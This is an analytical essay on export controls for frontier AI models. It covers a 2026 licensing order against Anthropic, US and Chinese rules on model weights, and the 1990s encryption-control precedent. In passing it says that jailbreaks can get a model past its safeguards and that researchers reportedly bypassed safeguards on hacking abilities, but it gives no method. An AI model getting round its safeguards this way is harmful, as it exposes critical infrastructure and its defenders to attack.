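# Export controls on frontier AI models, and how safety advocates should respond to government engagement

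## How export controls work and how they could reach an AI model

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to obtain a government licence before any foreign national could use two of its AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order 18 days later. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, calls the order unprecedented.

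Whether export controls are a good tool for the dangers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, depends on how the controls work. So does how safety advocates should respond when a government takes up their concern, perhaps with a tool they never asked for. *Export Control as National Security Policy*, a 2023 article by a Harvard research fellow in *Issues in Science and Technology*, traces much of the modern system to the 1940s, when officials worried mainly about goods leaving seaports. Much of the argument over AI is about how much that system can cover.

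### From the statute to a licence

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before a listed item, or knowledge about it, goes to foreign countries or persons. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), a law student's study of the field, describes how three US departments divide the work. The Treasury runs sanctions, the State Department licenses weapons, and the Commerce Department handles commercial AI along with other "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses.

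The department's power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Unlike earlier export-control statutes, ECRA has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. Under ECRA, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and applies the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The statute's text, in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), sets a maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for wilfully breaking the rules. It also allows a civil fine for each violation of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

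Most exports need no licence. The exporter has to work out whether a given sale does, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Introduction to Commerce Department Export Controls* reduces this to four questions: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

Thermal imaging cameras are a good example. Firefighters use them to see through smoke, and armies build them into military equipment. Suppose a US manufacturer wanted to sell some abroad in the summer of 2009, just after BIS had revised the rules for them in the Federal Register (2009).

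The manufacturer starts with the Commerce Control List, where every entry has a classification number. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* explains how to read these numbers. The camera's number is 6A003. The 6 stands for lasers and sensors, the A for equipment, and the last three digits fall in the range that the bureau uses for national-security controls. An item under Commerce's authority that is not on the list gets the label EAR99, and the seller can usually ship it freely.

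What an entry covers depends heavily on its technical details. In 2009 BIS set camera thresholds of 111,000 sensor elements and 60 frames a second. A camera with a 320-by-240 sensor (76,800 elements) fell below the element threshold, and one with a 640-by-480 sensor (307,200) fell above it.

The next step is to check the destination. BIS publishes a chart with countries down the side and reasons for control along the top. An X in a cell means that the sale needs a licence unless some exception applies. The larger camera generally needed one for every country except Canada. The smaller one, if sold as a finished camera and not for building into another product, needed none for Canada or 36 other countries, including Germany, Japan and South Korea. A seller still had to apply to export it to Brazil, though BIS said it would generally view such applications favourably unless the sale threatened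 to destabilise the region. BIS gave the growing number of foreign suppliers as one reason for relaxing the rule. It loosened the camera controls again in February 2024, this time for sales to the armed forces of close allies. BIS expected the changes to help US firms compete with foreign ones, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Removes, Adds Controls for Cameras, Systems, Components Exports* (2024).

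If the sale needs a licence, the manufacturer applies online and pays no fee. BIS looks at the item, the destination, the end use and the reliability of everyone involved, and it often passes the file to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Under ECRA, a decision should generally take no more than 30 days. A licence usually lasts two years.

An export can need a licence because of its buyer or purpose, even when the rules above wouldn't require one. Even the small camera going to Germany needed a licence if the seller knew that it would go to a military user or be built into military equipment. Lawyers call this an end-use or end-user control. BIS also controlled software that could speed up a slow camera, because a buyer could otherwise import a harmless camera and upgrade it. Jailbreaks create a similar problem for AI, because they can get a model that passed inspection to do what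 its safeguards are meant to block.

Finally, BIS kept the power to tell a single camera exporter, by individual notice, that it needed a licence for particular buyers. Such notices are called "is-informed" letters, and ECRA allows them generally. They are quick and bind one company, and BIS need not publish a rule or name a technical threshold that competitors could read and plan around. Commerce used this instrument against Anthropic. A slower and more open alternative is 0Y521, a temporary class on the control list where BIS can place an item while it decides on a permanent entry. Mayer Brown suggests that AI models could be placed in this class once officials have settled which technical features worry them.

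An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. If the camera maker hires an engineer from abroad and teaches her how to make the sensor, the law treats the lesson as an export to her home country, called a "deemed export". The details are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024). The rule covers technology and source code (the form of a program that people write and read) but not object code (the form that a machine runs). Green-card holders are exempt. For other foreign staff, the employer needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same knowledge to that person's country. When it does, it must file a separate application for each person, with a passport, a résumé and a plan for keeping the technology away from colleagues who lack permission. An AI laboratory with researchers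 from dozens of countries could have to file many applications.

Another ECRA provision that matters for AI requires the executive branch to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, through a process that involves several agencies and public comment. Officials must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development at home, and whether controls would slow its spread. The same section lets Commerce impose interim controls before that process is complete, simply by informing a company that it needs a licence.

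### Chips, weights and access

Three different things in AI could need a licence, and people who talk about "export controls on AI" often mean only one of them.

Chips are physical objects, so customs officers at either end can inspect a shipment. The manufacturer can refuse to sell, the US government can refuse a licence, and the receiving country can turn the shipment away. CSIS's *Export Controls*, a commentary from the Washington think tank, reports that after December 2025 BIS began approving licences case by case for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip for AI work, but that in January 2026 Chinese customs officials told agents the chips could not come in. Chip controls limit how much computing a country can do, but not which models it runs on the chips it already has.

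Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. They are stored as a computer file, which can be copied abroad over a network or on a drive while the original stays where it was. BIS has long counted uploads and downloads of software as possible exports, and in January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule on weights that its successor chose not to enforce. Such a rule is hard to enforce because customs officers will never see the file leave, and hardly anyone but the developer can stop it, by securing its computers well. If the developer makes the model "open-weight" by publishing the weights for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies.

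Access is the use of a running model over the internet, usually through an API, an interface for programs. A user in Toronto sends a request, the developer's computers in the United States run the model, and an answer goes back. The weights stay in the United States, and only the request and the answer cross the border. Before June 2026, it was doubtful whether this counted as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using cloud software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress had a bill pending, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

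Access is the easiest of these to cut off and to restore. The developer or the cloud company that hosts the model can close an account in seconds. Knowing whose account to close is harder, because ECRA defines a foreign person by citizenship and residence status, and an online service usually has only an email address and a payment card to identify a user. The definition also has little to do with danger, since it includes a Canadian student in Ohio but not an American criminal in the same town.

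### Why a general-purpose model counts as dual-use

Congress defined "dual-use" broadly, to cover any item that has civilian applications and also has applications in the military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law enforcement. Cremean argues that much commercial AI meets this definition, partly because cheap AI could improve the weapons of countries that lack sophisticated armed forces.

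Hacking is the clearest case. Programs contain flaws that their makers don't know about, called zero-days. A model that is good at finding them can help a hospital's technicians fix their systems before anyone attacks. An attacker may use a nearly identical request to find a way in, and if the model can also write working attack code, the attacker needs much less skill. ECRA lists the disruption of critical infrastructure among the harms that controls exist to prevent, so controlling this kind of ability fits well within the Act's purposes.

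According to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, the June order came after a US company warned officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on these hacking abilities. Two weeks later, the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

The control list already included hacking tools. The eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online edition of the regulations, has an entry, 5A004, for equipment that defeats or bypasses information security. It covers items designed to break encryption and items designed to extract raw data from a device by getting around its login controls. The entry depends on what the maker designed the item to do. That test is hard to apply to a frontier model, because its developer built it for many purposes and its ability to break into computers comes with its ability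 to program. BIS could write the camera's frame rate into a rule, but there is no agreed number for how dangerous a model is.

A Yale scholar, also writing in Issues in Science and Technology, raises a more fundamental objection, that export controls are meant to provide safety by restricting who may use a technology when the harm lies in how people use it. The objection seems overstated for missile parts, which few civilians want. It is stronger for a product that ordinary people use for ordinary work and that a domestic attacker can misuse as easily as a foreign one.

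### Who the safety advocates are

Safety advocates are the researchers, organisations and company staff who press for measures against severe harm from advanced AI. Some work at AI companies such as Anthropic, where they test models and build safeguards. They know the systems best, but they are paid by firms that a licensing rule would restrict. Independent research and campaign groups can speak more freely, but they often can't examine a model before release unless its developer agrees. Academics also make up a large part of the field, and many are foreign nationals, so a rule based on citizenship could cut off their access to the systems they study.

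Safety advocates disagree, sometimes sharply, about how likely a catastrophe is, whether open weights do more for research than for misuse, and whether national-security officials make good allies. Their view of export controls tends to depend on which danger they have in mind. Advocates who fear that a hostile state will get hold of a powerful model have an obvious reason to favour controls, but those who fear that developers will lose control of their own systems may find them irrelevant, because an American company can keep building and running the model at home without a licence.

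Anthropic as a company is distinct from the advocates on its staff. It presents itself as concerned with safety, but it was also the target of the June order and had revenue at stake, so its statements may also reflect those interests.

### Five tests

Five questions are worth asking about any instrument a government might use on frontier models. Congress itself wrote versions of most of them into ECRA.

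1. Does it reach the danger? A control that stops lawful users and misses the attacker has costs and no benefit.
2. Can the target get the same thing elsewhere? If a foreign supplier offers an equivalent, the control mostly changes who makes the sale. ECRA acknowledges that one country's controls work less well on items widely available abroad, and Cremean, writing before the June order, thought many controls on AI software would fail for that sort of reason.
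3. What does it cost? Lost sales, lost research and lost help for defenders all count against whatever safety the control buys, and ECRA permits controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy".
4. Who decides, and on what evidence? When one official can act on evidence that nobody outside can examine, mistakes are hard to catch and abuse is hard to rule out.
5. What does it lead others to do? Companies, allies and rivals all adjust, and their adjustments can outlast the control. The Harvard fellow puts the time needed to bring other governments into line at two years or more, which is a long time in AI. On chips, the trade lawyer who wrote the CSIS commentary, an opponent of wider controls, argues that the American restrictions have pushed China to speed up its drive to make its own.

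## Encryption in the 1990s: the closest precedent

Long before AI, the United States tried to keep encryption software from foreigners. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies relied on intercepting foreign communications, which good encryption would make unreadable to them. The government therefore classed encryption as a munition, and until 1983 every export needed its own State Department licence.

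The fullest assessment from the period is the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), written by an expert committee. It gives two purposes for the controls. The first was to slow the spread of strong encryption, which senior intelligence officials accepted would happen eventually. The second was to let the government see what companies were building, because exporters had to ask permission.

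### The 40-bit limit

An encryption key is a number, and the simplest attack is to try every possible one. A key of 40 binary digits, or bits, has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each further bit doubles that number. Under a 1992 agreement with the software industry, mass-market programs could move to the Commerce Department's milder rules if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Most stronger products stayed on the munitions list, where the State Department had no deadline for deciding on an application. Banks and the foreign branches of US firms could usually get stronger encryption.

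The committee could find no analytical basis for the figure of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, found a 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The following January an MIT undergraduate found one, also in eight days, with a single $83,000 graphics computer. That machine tested about 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try every 40-bit key. At the same speed, a 56-bit key would have taken up to 2,700 years.

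### What the limit achieved and what it cost

The controls slowed the use of encryption abroad. The National Research Council called their effect "nontrivial" and attributed it to American firms making over half of the world's information-technology sales. Few foreign companies built encryption into everyday programs such as word processors. Most people use whatever security comes with their software, so limiting encryption in American software weakened security for many people abroad.

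It is less clear how much of the delay came from the controls. Encryption was also rare inside the United States, where the law didn't restrict it, so a lack of interest probably explains part of the slow uptake. The major powers wrote their own encryption, which American controls didn't affect. The controls therefore worked better on casual users than on the governments that American intelligence most wanted to monitor.

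Critics argued that foreigners could buy encryption elsewhere. They cited a survey by a security company, Trusted Information Systems, which had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. The company had obtained fewer than a tenth of these products and knew the rest only from brochures. When the committee read some of the brochures for foreign products, it found serious weaknesses, including a British product that accepted a key of one character. But it had no reason to think that the American equivalents were better on average. A determined buyer could find a foreign substitute, but someone who wanted encryption inside an ordinary office program could not yet do so.

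The controls weakened Americans' own security. Companies preferred to sell one version of a product everywhere, so it had to be one they could export. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with 40-bit encryption. Netscape offered a browser with stronger encryption in shops and a weaker version for download, and most Americans used the download because it was easier to get. One company told the committee that intruders had copied files at a multinational's support office in China. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made it hard to install there.

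Nobody could reliably estimate the commercial cost. Estimates of the affected market ranged from a few hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions, and the committee could not narrow the range. Almost every company told the committee that licensing was unpredictable. One firm had waited more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, though officials had said approval would be a formality. The committee recommended that the government change its policy and encourage the wide use of encryption.

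### Zimmermann and Bernstein

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a software engineer, finished Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free encryption program. The Independent reported that a friend put it on the internet, where anyone in the world could copy it. Two years later Zimmermann learned that federal prosecutors were investigating how it had gone overseas. The Los Angeles Times (1994) compared trying to control programs like PGP to picking up mercury with bare hands.

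Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging anyone. Zimmermann had maintained that he did not post the program himself, according to the IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). The prosecutor gave no reason for stopping but stressed that the law had not changed, according to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*. A conviction might have frightened other programmers, but it would not have recalled the copies of PGP already in circulation. The free program also made it harder to explain why American companies could not sell something similar.

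As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in a mathematical paper, in source code and in plain English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a licence to "export" any of the three. He sued in February 1995, before publishing, arguing that the rules violated his right to free speech.

Judge Marilyn Patel held in 1996 that source code counts as speech, and later that year that the munitions rules were an unlawful "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking. In 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department rules that had replaced them. A Ninth Circuit appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), objecting to the "boundless discretion" that the rules gave officials. Agencies had 90 days to decide on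 a licence or refer it to the President, but a referral had no time limit, and no court could review the final decision. The rules also required a licence for encryption code on a floppy disk but not for the same code in a printed book.

The case has less legal force than its fame for establishing that code is speech suggests, because no appeal ruling in Bernstein's favour survives. Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a case history in an online archive of litigation, records that the appeal court withdrew the panel's opinion in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government loosened the rules before the rehearing. The court sent the case back in April 2000, and in 2003 Judge Patel ruled that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue.

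### Why the government gave way

The government began to relax its controls in November 1996, when President Clinton moved all encryption except that designed specifically for military use from the munitions list to Commerce Department control. In *Memorandum on Encryption Export Policy*, Clinton (1996) cited the growing use of encryption to protect privacy and the value of the market to American firms.

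The controls remained strict, however. An executive order issued the same day, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), declared that exports could do harm even if comparable products were available abroad. It added that the facts about foreign products could not be disclosed to the public or a court without exposing secrets. Officials could still consider foreign substitutes, but nobody could make them do so or check their reasoning.

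Commerce then used the controls to bargain with companies over how they designed their products. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), let a manufacturer export 56-bit products for two years if it promised to develop "recoverable" ones. These would let officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user's knowledge. The manufacturer had to submit a business plan and meet agreed milestones to renew its permission every six months.

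In January 2000 the government gave up most of these controls. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies sell encryption of any key length to businesses and individuals abroad, usually after a single technical review, and sell retail products to foreign governments too. Anyone publishing open source code only had to send the government a copy or the web address. Foreign employees of US companies no longer needed a licence to work on encryption in the United States. The government kept its restrictions on seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, and still required licences for many other sales to foreign governments.

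Commerce Secretary William Daley said the change adjusted the rules to "marketplace realities", according to the USIS Washington File's *Clinton Administration Streamlines Encryption Rules* (2000). One of these realities was companies' fear that the European Union would let encryption move freely among its members. The administration promised in the rule that American exporters would not lose out if that happened.

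The courts probably mattered as well. The White House announced the new policy on 16 September 1999, four months after the appeal panel had ruled for Bernstein and two weeks before the court withdrew the opinion. Daley did not mention the case, so we can only guess how much it influenced the policy. But the new freedom for open source code removed much of what Bernstein had complained about before the government had to defend the old rules again.

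### How well the comparison fits AI

Both sides of the argument over the June 2026 order against Anthropic have used this history. *From PGP to Mythos* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026), a TechCrunch article published a week after the order, presented the encryption controls as part of a history of export controls "that didn't stop anyone". *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reported that Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, defended controls on AI companies by citing past limits on exporting encryption and on foreign nationals' use of a technology.

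Michael is right that there is a precedent, even for restricting foreigners inside the United States, but it is awkward for him because a federal judge twice found the encryption rules unconstitutional and the government then abandoned most of them. The TechCrunch headline goes too far the other way. The controls stopped few determined people, but they delayed many others for years, which is what the intelligence officials had asked for.

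PGP was a small program that ran on its user's own computer. Once it was online, one copy abroad was enough to supply everyone else. A closed frontier model is a service, and Anthropic showed in June that a developer can switch one off worldwide. The history of PGP is therefore a poor guide to whether a government can cut off access to a closed model, but a much better guide to open-weight models. Those may need far more expensive computers than PGP did, which limits who can run them but doesn't help anyone recall the copies.

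Substitutes are also harder to make. A doctoral student could write an encryption program from published mathematics, whereas training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, so fewer suppliers can replace one that disappears. But customers can switch more quickly. A company in the 1990s that had built its network around one firm's software would have found it costly to switch, while a programmer who loses access to one hosted model can often open an account with another provider the same day.

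A leaky control is less useful for AI than it was for encryption because the dangers differ. An intelligence agency gains something from every message it can read, so the encryption controls had some value even though many targets escaped them. If the fear is that someone will use a model to attack a power grid, a control that stops nine out of ten attackers may still fail to prevent a blackout. Delay could be more useful than it was for encryption, though, if defenders use the time to find and fix the flaws the model would expose.

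Bernstein's free-speech argument also fits some AI controls better than others. The 1999 panel relied on the fact that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another. A researcher who publishes weights could try a similar argument, but people can't read weights as they read source code. The argument is weaker still for a customer who has only lost an account.

### Reinsch's dilemma

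William Reinsch ran export controls at the Commerce Department under Clinton and has watched the same argument recur ever since. In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, written for CSIS after the June order, he argues that controls that are too lax let hostile states get technology with military uses, while controls that are too strict deprive American firms of the revenue that pays for their next generation of products and lead foreign buyers to turn to other suppliers or help create them. The substitutes may be worse at first, but buyers prefer them to nothing.

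Reinsch says this happened with night-vision equipment, commercial communications satellites, high-performance computers, encryption, semiconductors, and semiconductor manufacturing equipment. He gives no dates or figures, and these cases may differ widely in how quickly substitutes appeared and how good they were. The loosening of the thermal-camera rules, which BIS attributed partly to foreign suppliers, fits his account.

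He is equally critical of people who want to sell American technology to everyone. He argues that some of it will reach China and Russia through careless sellers or smugglers. Such leaks did less damage when the United States had no hostile competitor close behind it, but in AI it now has one. He also considers uncontrolled access to AI dangerous and doubts that technical safeguards can ever be a permanent fix.

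Reinsch finds fault with every option, so he falls back on a comparison with a marathon, which a runner can win only by running faster or by tripping the other runner. He prefers running faster. That is a reasonable answer to the fear that China will overtake the United States, but it does little for people who worry about what the models themselves can do, because a country that develops AI faster also reaches the more dangerous models sooner.

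## Controls on model weights: the US rule of 2025 and China's draft of 2026

Of everything an AI company could export, model weights most resemble the encryption software of the 1990s. The US and China have both written export rules for them. The Biden administration issued its rule in January 2025, a week before it left office, and China published a draft in October 2026. The US government never enforced its rule and China's is still a draft, so there is little evidence of how either works in practice, but both are detailed enough to work out what they would do.

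### Entry 4E091

The American rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was mostly about chips. For weights, BIS added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if their training had taken more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), BIS used this count as a stand-in for how capable a model is. The firm put the threshold at roughly double what the most advanced models of the day had needed, so the entry covered no existing model.

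Officials can easily write a count of training operations into a rule, and developers know their own figures. But a regulator can't tell from the count whether a model is good at breaking into computers.

BIS required a licence for every country and sorted countries into three groups. The first held the United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. The second held Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. The third held everyone else. Countries in the third group got a quota for chips but very little for weights. BIS would presume against a licence for any company with its headquarters, or its parent's headquarters, outside the first group, so an Indian or Polish company faced the same presumption as a Chinese one.

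A company's headquarters often mattered more than where it stored the weights. A company based in a partner country could hold controlled weights without a licence anywhere except Macau and the embargoed countries, if it stored them in a facility that met BIS's security standards. An American cloud company could therefore run a controlled model in its own data centre in Mumbai, while an Indian competitor in the same city would have needed a licence that BIS expected to refuse. The standards covered the protection of chips and data, AI-specific cybersecurity, and the reliability of staff. Companies had until January 2026 to meet them.

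BIS avoided most of the paperwork that deemed exports usually involve by letting permanent employees of companies based in partner countries work with the weights regardless of nationality.

The rule also applied to weights made outside the United States. According to AGORA's archived copy of the regulation, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), 4E091 covered models trained abroad on American-controlled chips, as well as fine-tuned or compressed versions of them. Otherwise developers could have avoided the rule by training in another country. BIS also warned companies that rent out computing power to be careful when helping customers from outside the partner countries train such models. The companies were to ask whether the customer meant to export the model, and to apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply.

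BIS greatly narrowed these controls by exempting open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one. If a company trained an open model further and kept the new version private, that version was controlled only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher.

The exemption for weaker closed models makes sense, since there is little point in licensing a model when anyone can download a better one. The exemption for open weights is odder, because it let a developer put a controlled model's weights on the internet for everyone, including the Chinese army, without a licence. To send the same model privately to one hospital in Brazil, the developer needed a licence that BIS would probably have refused.

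### Theft, transfer and access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). It named chemical and biological weapons, hacking and mass surveillance as the dangers, and wanted to keep advanced models "out of the hands of malicious actors".

Such people can get weights if a developer hands them over or somebody steals them. A licence requirement works fairly well against handovers, because few companies would risk criminal charges for one sale, but it does not stop theft. BIS attached the security standards, which were the useful protection against theft, only to storage abroad. A developer that kept all its copies in the United States could comply with 4E091 without meeting those standards, even though a foreign intelligence service could try to steal the weights there too.

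The rule also required no licence for using a model through an API from abroad, even if the model was well over the threshold. That is a large gap for several of the dangers BIS had listed. An attacker who wants working attack code, for example, needs the model's help and may not care where the weights are.

A malicious actor with the weights is still more dangerous than one with only an account, because they can train the safeguards away and no developer can monitor the model or switch it off. Controlling weights is the right place to start against a hostile government that wants a permanent copy of the best American model, but probably the wrong one against a criminal group that wants to break into a hospital next week.

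### What became of the rule

Lawyers and reporters have described the AI Diffusion Rule both as rescinded and as merely unenforced. Each description was accurate at a different time.

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May BIS, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it was rescinding the rule and would replace it later, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The announcement did not remove the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations, where it stayed for another eighteen months, but BIS did not apply it. The United States therefore still had a control on model weights that it was choosing not to use when the Commerce Department sent its order to Anthropic in June 2026.

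The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a regulation that mostly concerns rented computing power. In it, BIS confirmed that it had never enforced the rule. Another law firm's note, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the change more precisely as the removal of "most" of the rule, and the surviving parts it identifies concern chips. BIS removed Entry 4E091. According to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), an investor newsletter hostile to the old rule, BIS also deleted the provision on foreign-made weights, the warning to cloud companies and the definition of "model weights".

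The November regulation is interim and open for public comment until 19 January 2027, but it is already in force. BIS no longer has a published rule for model weights, though it could presumably still restrict one company's weights with an is-informed letter.

None of this is evidence that a control on weights fails. Industry and allied governments had objected to the rule as a whole, which was mostly about chips. BIS dropped it before any developer had to apply for a licence, so nobody knows how many applications it would have produced or what it would have cost.

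### How long a control would have lasted

BIS exempted closed models weaker than the best open model, so a closed model stayed controlled under 4E091 only until somebody published a better open one.

Suppose BIS had enforced the rule in 2026 and Anthropic had used more than 10^26 operations to train Claude Fable 5.1, which it released on 1 September. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) offers a way to estimate how long the control would have lasted. It counts the days between the release of an open model's weights and the first day when a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on the same index. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model about level with Fable 5.1, came out on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1.

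The control on Fable 5.1 would have ended after about nine weeks, or slightly later if BIS had required the open model to be clearly better. A licence decision can take 30 days under ECRA, so a foreign company that applied on the day of release and was refused at the start of October could have downloaded a rough equivalent five weeks later. By December the control would have mattered only for newer models such as Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on the index against Kimi's 337.

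Sixty-four days is the shortest of the available figures. Among the other open releases that Raschka lists, the lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

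*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives the longest estimate of the lag. The lag was four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The private figure may be the better guide to real ability, because developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, deliberately or not. With that lag, Fable 5.1 would have stayed controlled until some time between May and July 2027. Even a lag of eight to ten months is shorter than the year BIS gave companies to bring their storage up to standard.

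These estimates leave out the time before release. BIS would have controlled a model's weights as soon as they met the definition, and developers often test a model privately before they sell it. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. A theft would probably do the most harm before release, when nobody else has a comparable model, so the control would have been somewhat more useful than the lag suggests.

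The entry's exact wording could have widened the exemption further. In its announcement, BIS compared how powerful the models were, but the entry itself, as Perkins Coie describes it, compared numbers of training operations. A closed model was exempt if its training had used fewer operations than the minimum needed to match the best open model.

Suppose, for illustration, that the best open model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and that an American company used 5 × 10^26 to train a closed model of the same ability. The closed model's weights would still need a licence because it used more operations, even though anyone could download an equally capable model. A second American company that trained a better model with only 1.5 × 10^26 operations would not need a licence. The entry would have penalised inefficient training, which has little to do with how dangerous a model is.

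On either reading, how long an American control lasted depended on when other developers published, and the most capable open models are Chinese. Raschka estimates that the best American one is about three months behind. Even if defenders used the delay well, a few months is a small benefit from a worldwide licensing system. China could also have lengthened or shortened the delay by changing its policy on open weights.

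### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue that China has used since 2001 to ban or restrict exports (商务部, 2026). Twenty-three are in AI, and the rest are in medicine and solar power. Companies may not export a prohibited technology, and they need a licence to export a restricted one.

The thresholds for large models are in an annex. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine South Wind Window, a model's core technology is restricted if it meets any one of three conditions:

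- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world

China's draft also controls some models because of their training data, whatever their size. It restricts models trained on data that China classes as "important" and bans the export of those trained on "core" data. It also sets numerical tests for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. One test is whether an agent can break a job into a chain of 20 or more steps and complete at least 90% of them. This comes closer to measuring ability than a count of operations does, but it doesn't measure danger.

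The magazine names three Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The draft would have little effect on most of these models, because the ministries excluded technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. ERNIE 5.0 is the exception, since its developer has kept it closed.

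Future open releases would need a licence, but the ministry would grant it automatically, its spokesperson told 谢 and 黄 (2026) in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. For everything else, the spokesperson's test was whether restricted technology moves from China to a foreign country. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad counts as an export, though a developer that installs it in its own cloud there can also get an automatic licence. Offering the model through an API, a website or an app does not count, and neither does a light version that runs on the user's own device.

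Beijing had considered stricter controls. In July, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about possibly restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report.

One part of the announcement, a registration requirement, has applied since 16 October. Companies must register with the commerce ministry before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there, and before a foreign party becomes its owner or gains control of it. The requirement also covers deals that were under way but incomplete on that date. Companies must report the parties, the destination, the intended use and the payment they expect. The ministry can require registration in other cases by sending a notice, similar to BIS's is-informed letter.

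The announcement requires registration and does not mention approval. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a state broadcaster's record of questions to the ministry, the spokesperson said the purpose was to learn what companies wanted to export and to guard against risks. Early signs are that the requirement has not delayed companies. On 22 October, 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from a state-media account, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing deals. A government outlet has an obvious reason to stress how smoothly the process is going, but the two companies did finish within a week.

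The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The duty to register continues until a revised catalogue takes effect, and the ministries set no date for that in the announcement.

Chinese officials give safety as one of their reasons. They propose to ban exports of AI technology that writes and alters malicious code, because it could help terrorists or criminals attack critical infrastructure. But they also want to keep valuable companies. Manus, an AI-agent company that began in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. The Chinese government blocked the sale in April 2026, and according to South Wind Window, the case pushed the new controls forward. The duty to register a foreign takeover fits the aim of keeping companies much better than the aim of preventing attacks. So does the top-ten condition, because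 it would apply to a leading model even if the model were harmless.

### Why both governments spared access

Both texts set a threshold of 10^26 operations, and neither restricts API access. The ministry's spokesperson defended the Chinese list partly by noting that other major economies already had controls, so earlier American rules may have made the list easier to justify. The two texts differ more in when a control ends and how they treat open weights.

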